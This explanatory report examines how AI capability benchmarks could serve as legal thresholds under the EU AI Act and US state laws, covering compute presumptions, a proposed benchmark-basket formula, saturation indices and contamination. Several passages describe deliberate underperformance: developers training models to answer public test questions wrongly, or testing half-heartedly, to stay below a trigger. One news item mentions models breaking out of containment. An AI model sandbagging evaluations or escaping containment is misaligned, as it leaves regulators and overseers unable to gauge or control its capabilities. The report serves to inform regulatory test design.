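# Saturation, contamination and version changes in AI capability tests with legal force

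## What is a capability test with legal force, and does any law have one?

An AI capability test is a fixed set of tasks, with rules for running and scoring them, that measures what an AI model or agent can do. Researchers often call these tests benchmarks. Some use exam questions with known answers. Others give the model a computer and a job, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a script checks whether the fix works. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and outsiders use them to compare models and track progress.

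A capability test has legal force when its result changes what the law requires or allows a developer to do. For example, a high score might oblige a company to notify a regulator, or a good result might allow it to put a product on the market. Legislators have reason to want such tests because recent AI laws place the heaviest duties on the most capable models, and testing is the most direct way to identify them. But a test can stop being useful within a year or two, as models reach the top score, train on the questions or become too capable for the tasks, while a statute may stand for decades.

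### The parts of a test

A capability test has tasks, a protocol and a score, and a test with legal force also has a threshold. The tasks are the questions or jobs given to the model. The protocol sets how the tester runs and marks them, including which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and how much computing time it can use. The score is a number that sums up the results, and the threshold is the score at which the legal consequence follows.

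The protocol can greatly affect a model's score. Suppose a model solves each task in a set one time in five, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per task it scores about 20%. With ten attempts per task, where a single success is enough, it scores 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, although neither the model nor the tasks have changed. A law with a threshold of 50% and no rule on attempts would leave the outcome to whoever runs the test. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI at the point of use, describes how developers get more capability out of a finished model by sampling its answers repeatedly, letting it reason for longer, or placing it in software that supplies tools and memory.

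A legal threshold can therefore sensibly refer only to a test version, meaning one dated, frozen combination of tasks and protocol. Versions can lose their value in several ways, including saturation and contamination. A test is saturated when the best models score so near the top, and so near each other, that it no longer separates them. Contamination means that a model's score has changed because the model was exposed to the questions, the answers or close copies of them before or during the test.

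### Trigger tests and clearance tests

How much a wrong score matters depends on how the law uses the score. A high score on a trigger test brings legal duties, while a good result on a clearance test brings permission or shows that the developer has complied with a rule.

If contamination adds ten points to a model's score on a trigger test, it may push a middling model over the threshold. The developer then pays for risk assessments, security measures and incident reports that the legislator meant for stronger models, which is wasteful but does not make the public less safe. On a clearance test that measures how reliably a model refuses to help someone build a weapon, the same ten points may push an unsafe model over the threshold, and the regulator is then reassured by a score the model reached because it had seen the questions.

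Clearance tests and trigger tests also give developers different incentives. A developer gains from an inflated score on a clearance test, so it has little reason to search for contamination. On a trigger test it gains from a low score, so it will search for contamination eagerly. The risk is then half-hearted testing, since a tester who allows few attempts and provides poor tools can get a low score from a strong model.

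The same tasks can be used in both trigger tests and clearance tests. A test of hacking skill works as a trigger test if a high score brings duties, and as a clearance test if a developer submits a low score as proof that its model is harmless. In that clearance test, the developer loses a permission it deserved if the score is inflated, and the result is falsely reassuring if the score is too low.

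### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability, such as being able to break into a specified computer network without human help. A relative threshold is whatever level of capability the most advanced models have at the time.

As the technology improves, more models pass an absolute threshold, until the duties fall on quite ordinary products. That may be right if the capability is dangerous in anybody's hands. A relative threshold moves with the leading models and keeps the duties on a small group, but a model that was at the frontier two years ago may fall below it because its rivals have improved, even though the model is as dangerous as it was then. A relative threshold also needs somebody to decide which models count as the most advanced. Almost no other model will match the best one, but if the group contains the best ten, a model need only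 match the tenth.

Errors behave differently too, and a little algebra helps to show how. Let c be a model's true capability on the scale of the test and e the inflation of its score. Let c_r and e_r be the same quantities for the leading model that serves as the yardstick. With an absolute threshold T, duties follow if

c + e ≥ T,

and inflation can only push a model towards the duties. With a relative threshold of matching the yardstick, duties follow if

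c + e ≥ c_r + e_r.

Contamination that inflates both scores equally cancels out. Contamination that inflates only the yardstick's score raises the bar, and a model that truly matches the frontier escapes its duties. So the comfortable view that contamination of a trigger test merely causes needless duties holds for absolute thresholds and can fail for relative ones. (The sum also assumes that neither score is near the ceiling. When both are, a model can appear to match a yardstick that is in truth well ahead of it.)

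### The EU AI Act

Neither the EU AI Act nor the frontier-AI laws of California and New York use a numerical score on a capability test to trigger legal duties. The EU Act comes closest, because it refers to benchmarks and defines its standard in terms of capability.

The Act defines general-purpose AI models as those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and it classes the strongest as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Their providers, the companies that develop them and place them on the EU market, must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

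The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments, sets out two ways for a model to enter the category. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs in the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the assessor judges with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide to place a model there if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

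Article 3(64) defines "high-impact" capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold is relative, so it rises whenever a better model appears. The definition doesn't list dangerous abilities or set a fixed level that a model must reach. Article 51 names no test, scale or record-keeper, although the word "recorded" suggests that somebody has measured the leading models and kept the results. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), calls "the most advanced models" a deliberately broad standard that people expect to evolve, and notes that the Commission has wide leeway in applying it.

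The relative standard also applies to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page prints beside the article. A systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, with a significant effect on the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Read literally, this definition would exclude even a grave harm if any mid-ranking model could cause it.

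#### Compute as a stand-in for capability

In practice, classification depends mainly on training compute rather than a test score. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations) to train it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines calls the first route the "compute threshold condition". In its answers to common questions about the Act, the Commission says it does not expect providers below 10^25 to notify it or to comply with the safety duties unless it has designated their model. On the wording of Article 51(1)(a) alone, a model trained with less compute would fall in the category if it had a frontier-level benchmark score, but as the Commission applies the Act, that score has no effect unless the Commission designates the model.

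A compute threshold is practical because a developer must set aside computing power before training starts, so it can know in advance whether it will cross the threshold. The Commission expects it to make this estimate before a large training run. A developer can't get a capability score until it has a model to test. The drawback of the compute threshold is that 10^25 is an absolute number used as a proxy for a relative standard. As developers spend more on training, models just above 10^25 fall further behind the leading models, but the presumption still covers them unless the Commission uses its power to update the figure.

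#### Where a test result can change the outcome

A provider above the threshold can contest the classification, and benchmark results can already matter when it does. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. In the Commission's reading, the provider can do this by giving evidence that the model's capabilities do not match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the category from that moment, but the duties apply until then.

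Such a provider wants low scores and also supplies the evidence, so the risk of half-hearted testing is greatest here. The Act offsets this somewhat by placing the burden of proof on the provider, and the Commission may attach conditions for a later reassessment where the information is uncertain. Safety measures generally do not help the provider's case because, in the Commission's view, they reduce the risk but the model still presents one. There is no pass mark, and Technology's Legal Edge describes the criteria as qualitative and discretionary, so a provider cannot know beforehand what score, on what test, would be low enough.

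Test results can also support a decision by the Commission to designate a model that the compute presumption does not cover. In making that decision, the Commission must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its number of users. Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, but sets no numerical threshold. The annex's one numerical presumption is that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

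On point (e), the European Commission has said that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. The statement comes from an answer about AI agents, which are systems that take actions in their environment as well as producing text. It matters for the design of any future test, because the test protocol largely determines which tools a model can use. A model that fails a task with only a text prompt may complete it with a web browser and a place to run code, so the choice of tools in the test can decide the designation. However, the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Its guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding either, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

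Another gap is that a test score describes only the version tested, while the law can treat several versions as one model. The European Commission does this for every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training), even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. It reasons, sensibly, that nobody can yet draw a good line between minor and major modifications. But later training can raise a model's abilities considerably, so a low score that supported a successful rebuttal in January may not describe the same legal "model" in June.

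Once a model is in the category, Article 55 separately obliges its provider to test it with "standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools", including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must carry out and document these tests, but the model does not have to reach a set score. The requirement therefore falls short of a full clearance test, although a regulator could build one on top of it.

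### Has the Commission designated a model for its capabilities?

The European Commission's own pages up to late November 2026 show no sign that it has designated a model. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a news item of 25 November 2026, describes the first enforcement actions and the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had broken out of containment, but it mentions no designation. The Commission's answers to common questions explain the power to designate but name no model that it has designated.

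An omission from a news item is weaker evidence than an official register would be. Article 52(6) of the Act requires the Commission to publish such a register, a list of models with systemic risk, and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. If the list gave the ground for each entry, it would settle the question.

An early designation on capability grounds is unlikely because the scientific panel, whose alerts can start the process, is new. The Commission appointed it only in June 2026, and in November it was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations. The methods are also at an early stage. The European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) presents work by outside experts on how to decide when a model might pose systemic risk, including a proposed framework for categorising models.

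Enforcement has so far concentrated on how providers behave once they are subject to the rules. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models for the Commission, sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026. One set covered safety, security and independent evaluations, and the other covered copyright and summaries of training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, though some campaigners doubt that it has the means. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute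 and evaluation results. Their complaint applies to compute thresholds as much as to capability tests, since a regulator usually gets both the compute figure and the test score from the company.

### Laws outside the EU

Compute is the usual trigger outside the EU too. Ansari compares the EU presumption with Britain's emerging non-statutory regime and the reporting rule in US Executive Order 14110, which applied above 10^26 operations until its revocation. Ansari finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and do not cover the computing power used to run the model. This finding fits the EU presumption better than the Act as a whole, because designation under Article 51(1)(b) has no compute condition, and the Commission's remark about autonomy and tool use shows that it is willing to look at how a model operates after training.

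American state laws follow the same pattern. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and applies its heavier duties only to developers of such models whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developers choose the tests and the numbers. They can therefore replace a saturated test, or an inconvenient one, without waiting for a legislature.

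Regulators have reason to look beyond training compute because developers can get around thresholds based on it. Ansari reports four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a model with frontier capabilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model runs. As an illustration, he suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples or reasons at length. He offers no measurement to support that hundredfold gap, so it is little guide to the size of the problem. He concludes that training compute remains useful for a first screening but that regulators need something else after it. Capability evaluations are one of the additions he finds in the literature.

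China has a different kind of testing standard. Its security requirements for generative-AI services, first set out in the technical document TC260-003 and now in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, require providers to test their services against banks of questions and reportedly to refresh those banks on a schedule. The refresh rule directly addresses the problem of stale questions. But the tests cover whether a service produces forbidden content and whether it refuses the requests it should refuse. The standard is therefore a clearance test of content safety, which a service could pass regardless of its skill at hacking or biology.

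## What would a capability test for the EU AI Act look like?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, has published one worked design for such a test. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's scores on several public benchmarks into one number and compares that number with a threshold. Its three authors belonged to a pool of 15 outside experts who advised the JRC between September 2024 and June 2025. The JRC's editors stress in a note at the front that the study is the authors' own opinion and not Commission policy. The study leaves open whether its method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51. The JRC said only that it expected the findings of the whole collection, of which the study is one part, to inform policy work under the Act.

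The case for the design is that benchmark scores are a closer measure of capability than training compute is. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get quite different models because one had better data, but a compute threshold treats the two models alike.

### Choosing the benchmarks

The authors propose a "basket" of six existing benchmarks. Four of them set questions or short exercises:

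- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, with ten possible answers to each.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. Experts with doctorates get about 65% of them right and skilled non-experts with web access about 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independent test results.
- MATH level 5 is the hardest of five grades of mathematics problems.
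- HumanEval has short programming exercises.

The other two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test models as agents. In SWE-bench Verified a model has to repair real software faults, and in MLE-bench it has to do machine-learning engineering tasks. Both are expensive to run in full, so the proposed test would use a subset of each, for example 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

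A benchmark has to meet five criteria to enter the basket. It must be generally accepted, which a regulator could judge by whether more than 100 papers cite it or whether developers use it to compare their best models. It must measure general abilities or add a skill that the rest of the basket lacks. It must not be saturated, and Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the ceiling. It must be public. It must also take little money and time to run, with suggested limits of $1,000 in fees and three days of one skilled person's time. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that indicators such as citation counts are arbitrary and open to cherry-picking, so they would let the regulator make the final decision on each benchmark.

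### Turning four scores into one

The paper combines the scores using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for summarising many related measurements in a few numbers. The regulator starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It subtracts each column's average and divides by the column's spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores does not dominate. PCA then finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, this sum is close to an overall average. The paper interprets it as a measure of general capability.

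The idea comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in a table of benchmark scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), capability scores of this type predicted performance on other, more complex tasks better than compute or model size did.

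For their worked example the authors ran only the four question-and-answer benchmarks, on 33 models, and arrived at this formula:

S = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

S is the overall score. M, G, L and H are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. The constant at the end puts the average model in the table at zero. GPQA Diamond has the largest multiplier because the 33 models' scores on it were less spread out. After rescaling, the four benchmarks count almost equally. The lack of an agent test is a real omission, since the Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation.

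The threshold is the score of a reference model. The paper uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 0.99. It calls this choice arbitrary. In a real test, the regulator would pick the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds.

Take Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the version of October 2024, as an example. It scored 77.5% on MMLU-Pro, 56.1% on GPQA Diamond, 56.6% on MATH level 5 and 93.9% on HumanEval. The sum is

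2.015 + 1.834 + 1.302 + 1.859 − 5.25 = 1.76,

which is well above 0.99, so the model would have high-impact capabilities. (The study prints 1.779, because its authors calculated with unrounded weights.) Rounding matters more for GPT-4o itself. Its four scores put through the published formula give 0.977, so the reference model narrowly fails the threshold that it defines. A regulator would have to publish the weights to more decimal places, or say how to round.

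The scale also has a maximum score of 4.90 (2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25), which a model reaches by answering every question on all four benchmarks correctly. No model can score higher, however capable. The highest-scoring model in the paper's table, OpenAI's o3-mini of January 2025, had already reached 3.11, more than half way from the threshold to the maximum.

### Testing in steps

To avoid running expensive tests on weaker models, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose running the basket in three steps, with illustrative cut-offs. If a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, testing stops and the regulator does not assume that it has high-impact capabilities. The rest go on to GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, where the cut-offs are 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this second step take the remaining benchmarks and get an overall score.

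The second step needs to be worded more precisely. It excludes a model that scores "lower than 40% and 45% respectively", which could mean that one low score is enough or that both must be low. Both readings give the same result for all 33 models, but they might not for a model with uneven scores. For example, a model with 85% on MMLU-Pro, 70% on GPQA Diamond, 40% on MATH level 5 and 95% on HumanEval would score 2.05 on the formula, twice the threshold, but if one low score is enough, it would be excluded before the formula was applied.

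### The trial on 33 models

Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, scored at least as high as GPT-4o. A plain average of the four percentages picks out the same nine, so the PCA adds little in this example. The paper partly anticipates this and offers a simplified version with scores from 0 to 1 and either equal weights or weights set by the regulator. It recommends this version to an authority that wants something easy to explain. The PCA's single number is its first component, which covered only 69% of the variation in the scores.

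The capability score and the compute presumption can classify a model differently. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, far below the capability threshold. But Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts its training at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the Act's threshold of 10^25. Meta could use a score like this as evidence to rebut the presumption.

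Some rows of the table are plainly wrong, and the paper presents the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept reaching its output limit before it gave an answer. It got 7% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, describes a related fault in which a strict marking script gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so a model can score below chance. Under a trigger test, a result like DeepSeek-R1's would have exempted a leading model from the duties attached to the test.

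The authors then checked how far the ranking depends on details by comparing rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points on every score | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
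| 20 of the 33 models removed before calculating the weights | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes but call for a more rigorous analysis. That seems fair for ranking models in general, but a legal test has to determine which side of the threshold each model falls on, and a ranking of all 33 can stay nearly the same while models near the threshold cross it. With the weights held fixed, noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark typically moves a model's overall score by about 0.13. Mistral Large, the best model below the threshold, missed it by 0.05. Three or four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond would have put it in the regulated class.

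The test protocol can shift the threshold by more than that. GPT-4o scored 43.9% on GPQA Diamond in the study. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, which also reports independent results, gives 50.3% and 53.8% for two dated versions of the same model. Some of the gap may come from the difference in versions. But if a regulator took the reference score from Vals AI and changed nothing else, the threshold would rise to between 1.2 and 1.3, and Qwen2.5-72B, which passed at 1.11, would fall below it. A regulator therefore has to test the candidate and the reference model under the same protocol. The study's protocol is detailed for the question-and-answer benchmarks. The model reasons step by step, sees no worked examples and runs at a fixed randomness setting, and on three of the four benchmarks the tester averages three runs. For agents, the protocol requires only a few basic tools.

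### New tests and thresholds every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator revise the benchmarks, the threshold and the run instructions every six months. The regulator would drop saturated benchmarks from the basket and add new ones, perhaps on the advice of an expert group. It would also move the threshold to keep it between the weakest model that counts as "most advanced" and the strongest that does not.

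This instruction shows how much the formula depends on judgement. Somebody has to decide which models are the most advanced before there is a number to compare other models with. The formula is useful because it then applies that decision consistently to models the regulator has not considered.

The paper accepts that some models will lose their high-impact status when the threshold rises. It also notes that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Neither is in the table, but o1-preview, an early release of o1, is listed at 2.79. With that as the threshold, the regulated class would shrink from nine models to two, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 would be among those no longer covered. Models lose their status this way because the Act's definition is relative, so any test faithful to it would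 have the same effect.

### Public questions and self-testing

A provider can test its own model only if it has the questions. The study therefore recommends that, where providers test themselves, every question be available for download and not just through an online service that the regulator runs. But developers train models on text from the internet, where published questions and answers spread. To reduce this risk, the study suggests that the regulator might keep hidden test sets or add private benchmarks, but providers could not run those themselves. The study leaves the regulator to choose between giving up some self-assessment and accepting some contamination.

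A developer that wants a low score could also exploit public questions by training its model to get them wrong while leaving the underlying ability mostly intact. The test's steps make this easier, because a score under 65% on MMLU-Pro is enough to end the test. The proposal would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch it. If the regulator got a substantially better result using the provider's stated method, the regulator's figure would replace the provider's.

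They also count on reputation, because customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. There is some evidence that developers' figures can be trusted. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs, and most agreed closely. But those developers wanted high scores and had no legal reason to want low ones. Reputation also protects a benchmark only while customers look at it, and they are likely to stop once it no longer separates good models from better ones.

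### How the basket has aged

The study, published in October 2025, already described one test in the basket, HumanEval, as plausibly saturated by May of that year and another, MMLU-Pro, as possibly close. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU-Pro* page now lists that benchmark as saturated, and Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models for the same reason. OpenAI stopped updating *simple-evals*, its public collection of results on several of these tests, in July 2025. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a post by OpenAI, calls that benchmark "increasingly contaminated". In a Hacker News thread that kmdupree started about the post, a commenter who identifies himself as one of the benchmark's creators put the top score at 93.9%.

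The table compares GPT-4o's results in the study with high scores from other testers on the four benchmarks in the formula. The MMLU-Pro figure is from Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro* page, and the HumanEval figure is from a comparison published by Sarvam, an Indian AI company. Testers use different protocols, so small gaps between scores mean little.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o in the study | High score elsewhere | Model and source |
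|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 89.8% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Artificial Analysis |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.9% | 96.3% | GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis |
| MATH level 5 | 47.6% | 98.1% (on MATH-500, a different selection from the same problems) | o3, OpenAI |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 97.6% | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, Sarvam |

HumanEval no longer ranks models sensibly. OpenAI reports a score of 88.4% for o3 at its high setting, which is lower than GPT-4o's score in the study, even though o3 is much stronger on science questions.

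GPT-4o is now far too low a bar. Sarvam reports 80.0% on MMLU-Pro and 92.1% on HumanEval for Sarvam-30B, a small model that anyone can download, and its model card gives 66.5% on GPQA Diamond. There is no figure for MATH level 5, but using its 97.0% on MATH-500 instead gives a score of 3.06, three times the threshold. Even with 45% on MATH level 5, the cut-off in the second step, the model would score 1.86. A test frozen in 2025 would now classify Sarvam-30B as one of the most advanced models in the world.

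A newer reference model would fix that but would not raise the ceiling. A hypothetical model with the highest score in the table on every benchmark would reach 4.42, less than half a point below the ceiling. When models get that close, the regulator has to replace benchmarks, as researchers already do. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes moving to a harder successor as the prevailing response, with HumanEval giving way to HumanEval+ and SWE-bench to SWE-bench Pro. But the formula's multipliers and constant are calculated from scores on the old benchmarks. The regulator would have to recalculate them for the new ones, and a score of 0.99 on the new scale might not represent the same capability as 0.99 on the old one.

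## When is a benchmark saturated, and does that matter to a legal threshold?

A regulator that drops saturated benchmarks from a legal test needs a rule for recognising them, and its choice of rule can determine whether a benchmark stays in the test. One published rule is based on how far the best models are from a perfect score, and another on whether their scores differ by more than chance would explain.

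### Two definitions of saturation

The one-point rule of Hobbhahn and colleagues requires the three best models to score within one percentage point of the ceiling, normally 100%, before a benchmark counts as saturated. Some benchmarks have mistakes in their answer keys that would keep even a perfect model below 100%, and the regulator has discretion to lower the ceiling for these. The rule works for any score that has a maximum.

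Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, start from the purpose of a benchmark, which is to tell models apart. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone can reach. Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that chance alone might produce. Let s₁ and s₅ be the two scores, as fractions between 0 and 1, and let n be the number of questions. Then

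SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, meaning the typical size of its random error, and R is the gap divided by SE. The index is 1 when the two models have the same score and falls towards 0 as their scores move apart. Results fall into five categories: very low (under 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high (above 0.9).

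The exponent α controls how much the number of questions counts. In the usual formula for a standard error, α is 1. Akhtar and colleagues set it at 0.5, which replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a benchmark with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. They did this because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With α at 1, the largest would have had tiny standard errors and would have looked unsaturated even if the top models' scores were very similar. The reason is sensible, but 0.5 is still a convention rather than a measured value.

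The index also leaves out half of the definition, the distance to the ceiling. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at it. LiveBench, which is updated regularly, gets an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%. The paper uses a separate term, stagnation, for models that are level with each other well below the ceiling, but the index gives stagnation and saturation the same high value. The difference matters to a regulator because a stagnant benchmark may start separating models again when a better model arrives.

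### The same benchmark under both rules

If the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best scores 93% on a benchmark with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the benchmark is not saturated under the one-point rule, because even the best model is four points short of the ceiling. The rule is very demanding at this size. To meet it in a single run, each of the three best models could miss only one question, because two misses would leave it at 98.99%.

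The index depends on α:

| α | Questions as counted | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32.2 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 14 | 8.6 points | 0.35 | 0.88 | high |
| 1 | 198 | 2.3 points | 1.31 | 0.18 | low |

So the same scores can put the benchmark in either the "high" or the "low" category. A benchmark in the "low" category may still not separate the models well. Under the usual statistical convention, which Akhtar and colleagues also use, a difference is reliable at the 95% level only when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, by which point the index has fallen to about 0.02. With α at 1, the benchmark in the example is in the "low" category even though its best and fifth-best models are statistically indistinguishable.

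The disagreement also arises with real scores. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the five best models scored 99.2%, 99.0%, 98.3%, 98.2% and 98.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With the default α, the index for MATH-500 is 0.92, or "very high", but with α at 1 it would be 0.14. Under the one-point rule, MATH-500 is not saturated, because the third-best model is 1.7 points short of 100%. Few people would choose a benchmark like that to rank leading models, so the default index gives the more sensible answer here.

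The one-point rule works worst on small benchmarks. In the proposed 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, each task is worth two points, so the subset could count as saturated only if all three leading models solved every task. If one marking script rejected correct solutions, the subset would stay in legal use indefinitely unless the regulator noticed the fault and lowered the ceiling.

### Writing a retirement rule

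Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depended on their own choices. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of their 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. When they changed it to 0, 14 (23.3%) did. When they compared the leading model with the third-best instead of the fifth-best, 29 (48.3%) did. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92 (1 would mean the same order). They add that most benchmarks that changed category moved only to a neighbouring one, and they conclude that the underlying signal is stable.

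That is good enough for research on what makes benchmarks saturate, but not for a law requiring that any benchmark with an index of 0.7 or more be retired. A developer that disliked the outcome could recalculate the index with another defensible α and often get a different outcome. A legal rule would have to fix α, the number of models and the cut-off in advance. It would also need to name the source of the scores, since Akhtar and colleagues found that one benchmark may have several leaderboards with different test conditions, and that many are out of date.

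The stable ranking suggests that a regulator reviewing a basket of benchmarks every six months could use the index to decide which one to replace first. It could use another criterion to decide whether that benchmark needs replacing.

GPQA Diamond shows why the index shouldn't settle both questions. In the study's data from 2025, the five best models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, which gives an index of 0.80 with the default setting. (The study lists 564 questions for the benchmark, but the correct number is 198, which raises the index to 0.88, in the same category.) The best score has since reached 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' results. A regulator that retired GPQA Diamond in 2025 because of its high index would have discarded a benchmark that could still measure several points of improvement.

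### How common is saturation?

With their default settings, Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 15 of the 60 benchmarks and very high saturation in another 14. They chose the 60 mainly from benchmarks that appeared repeatedly in developers' reports, and left out any without reasonably current results. The true share of saturated benchmarks may well be higher, because those that developers abandon as too easy tend to lack current results and so be excluded.

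Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be highly saturated, but the difference in the raw data was not statistically significant (42.9% of those less than two years old, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old). In a regression that considered many properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent association with saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index value for the same gap. The 42.9% figure is probably more useful to a legislator, because if so many benchmarks are highly saturated within two years, a law can't rely on a test staying useful for, say, its first three years and then expiring.

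The study found no visible benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. If privacy halved the risk of saturation, from 50% to 25%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and privacy would appear to make no difference. Even when secrecy keeps models from seeing the answers in advance, they can still saturate a benchmark by becoming good enough to work them out.

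Benchmarks with free-form answers did not stay useful longer than multiple-choice ones either. Expert-written benchmarks did better than others of similar age, and the paper mentions ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, as one that had stayed unsaturated for a long time. That example is already less convincing, because Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 94% on the first version of ARC-AGI in February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

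### How long do hard tests last?

Developers try to make new benchmarks hard enough to last, with limited success. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) notes that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within 18 months of its publication. A more recent case is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. It was not saturated under the one-point rule, however, because one problem out of 43 is worth more than two points.

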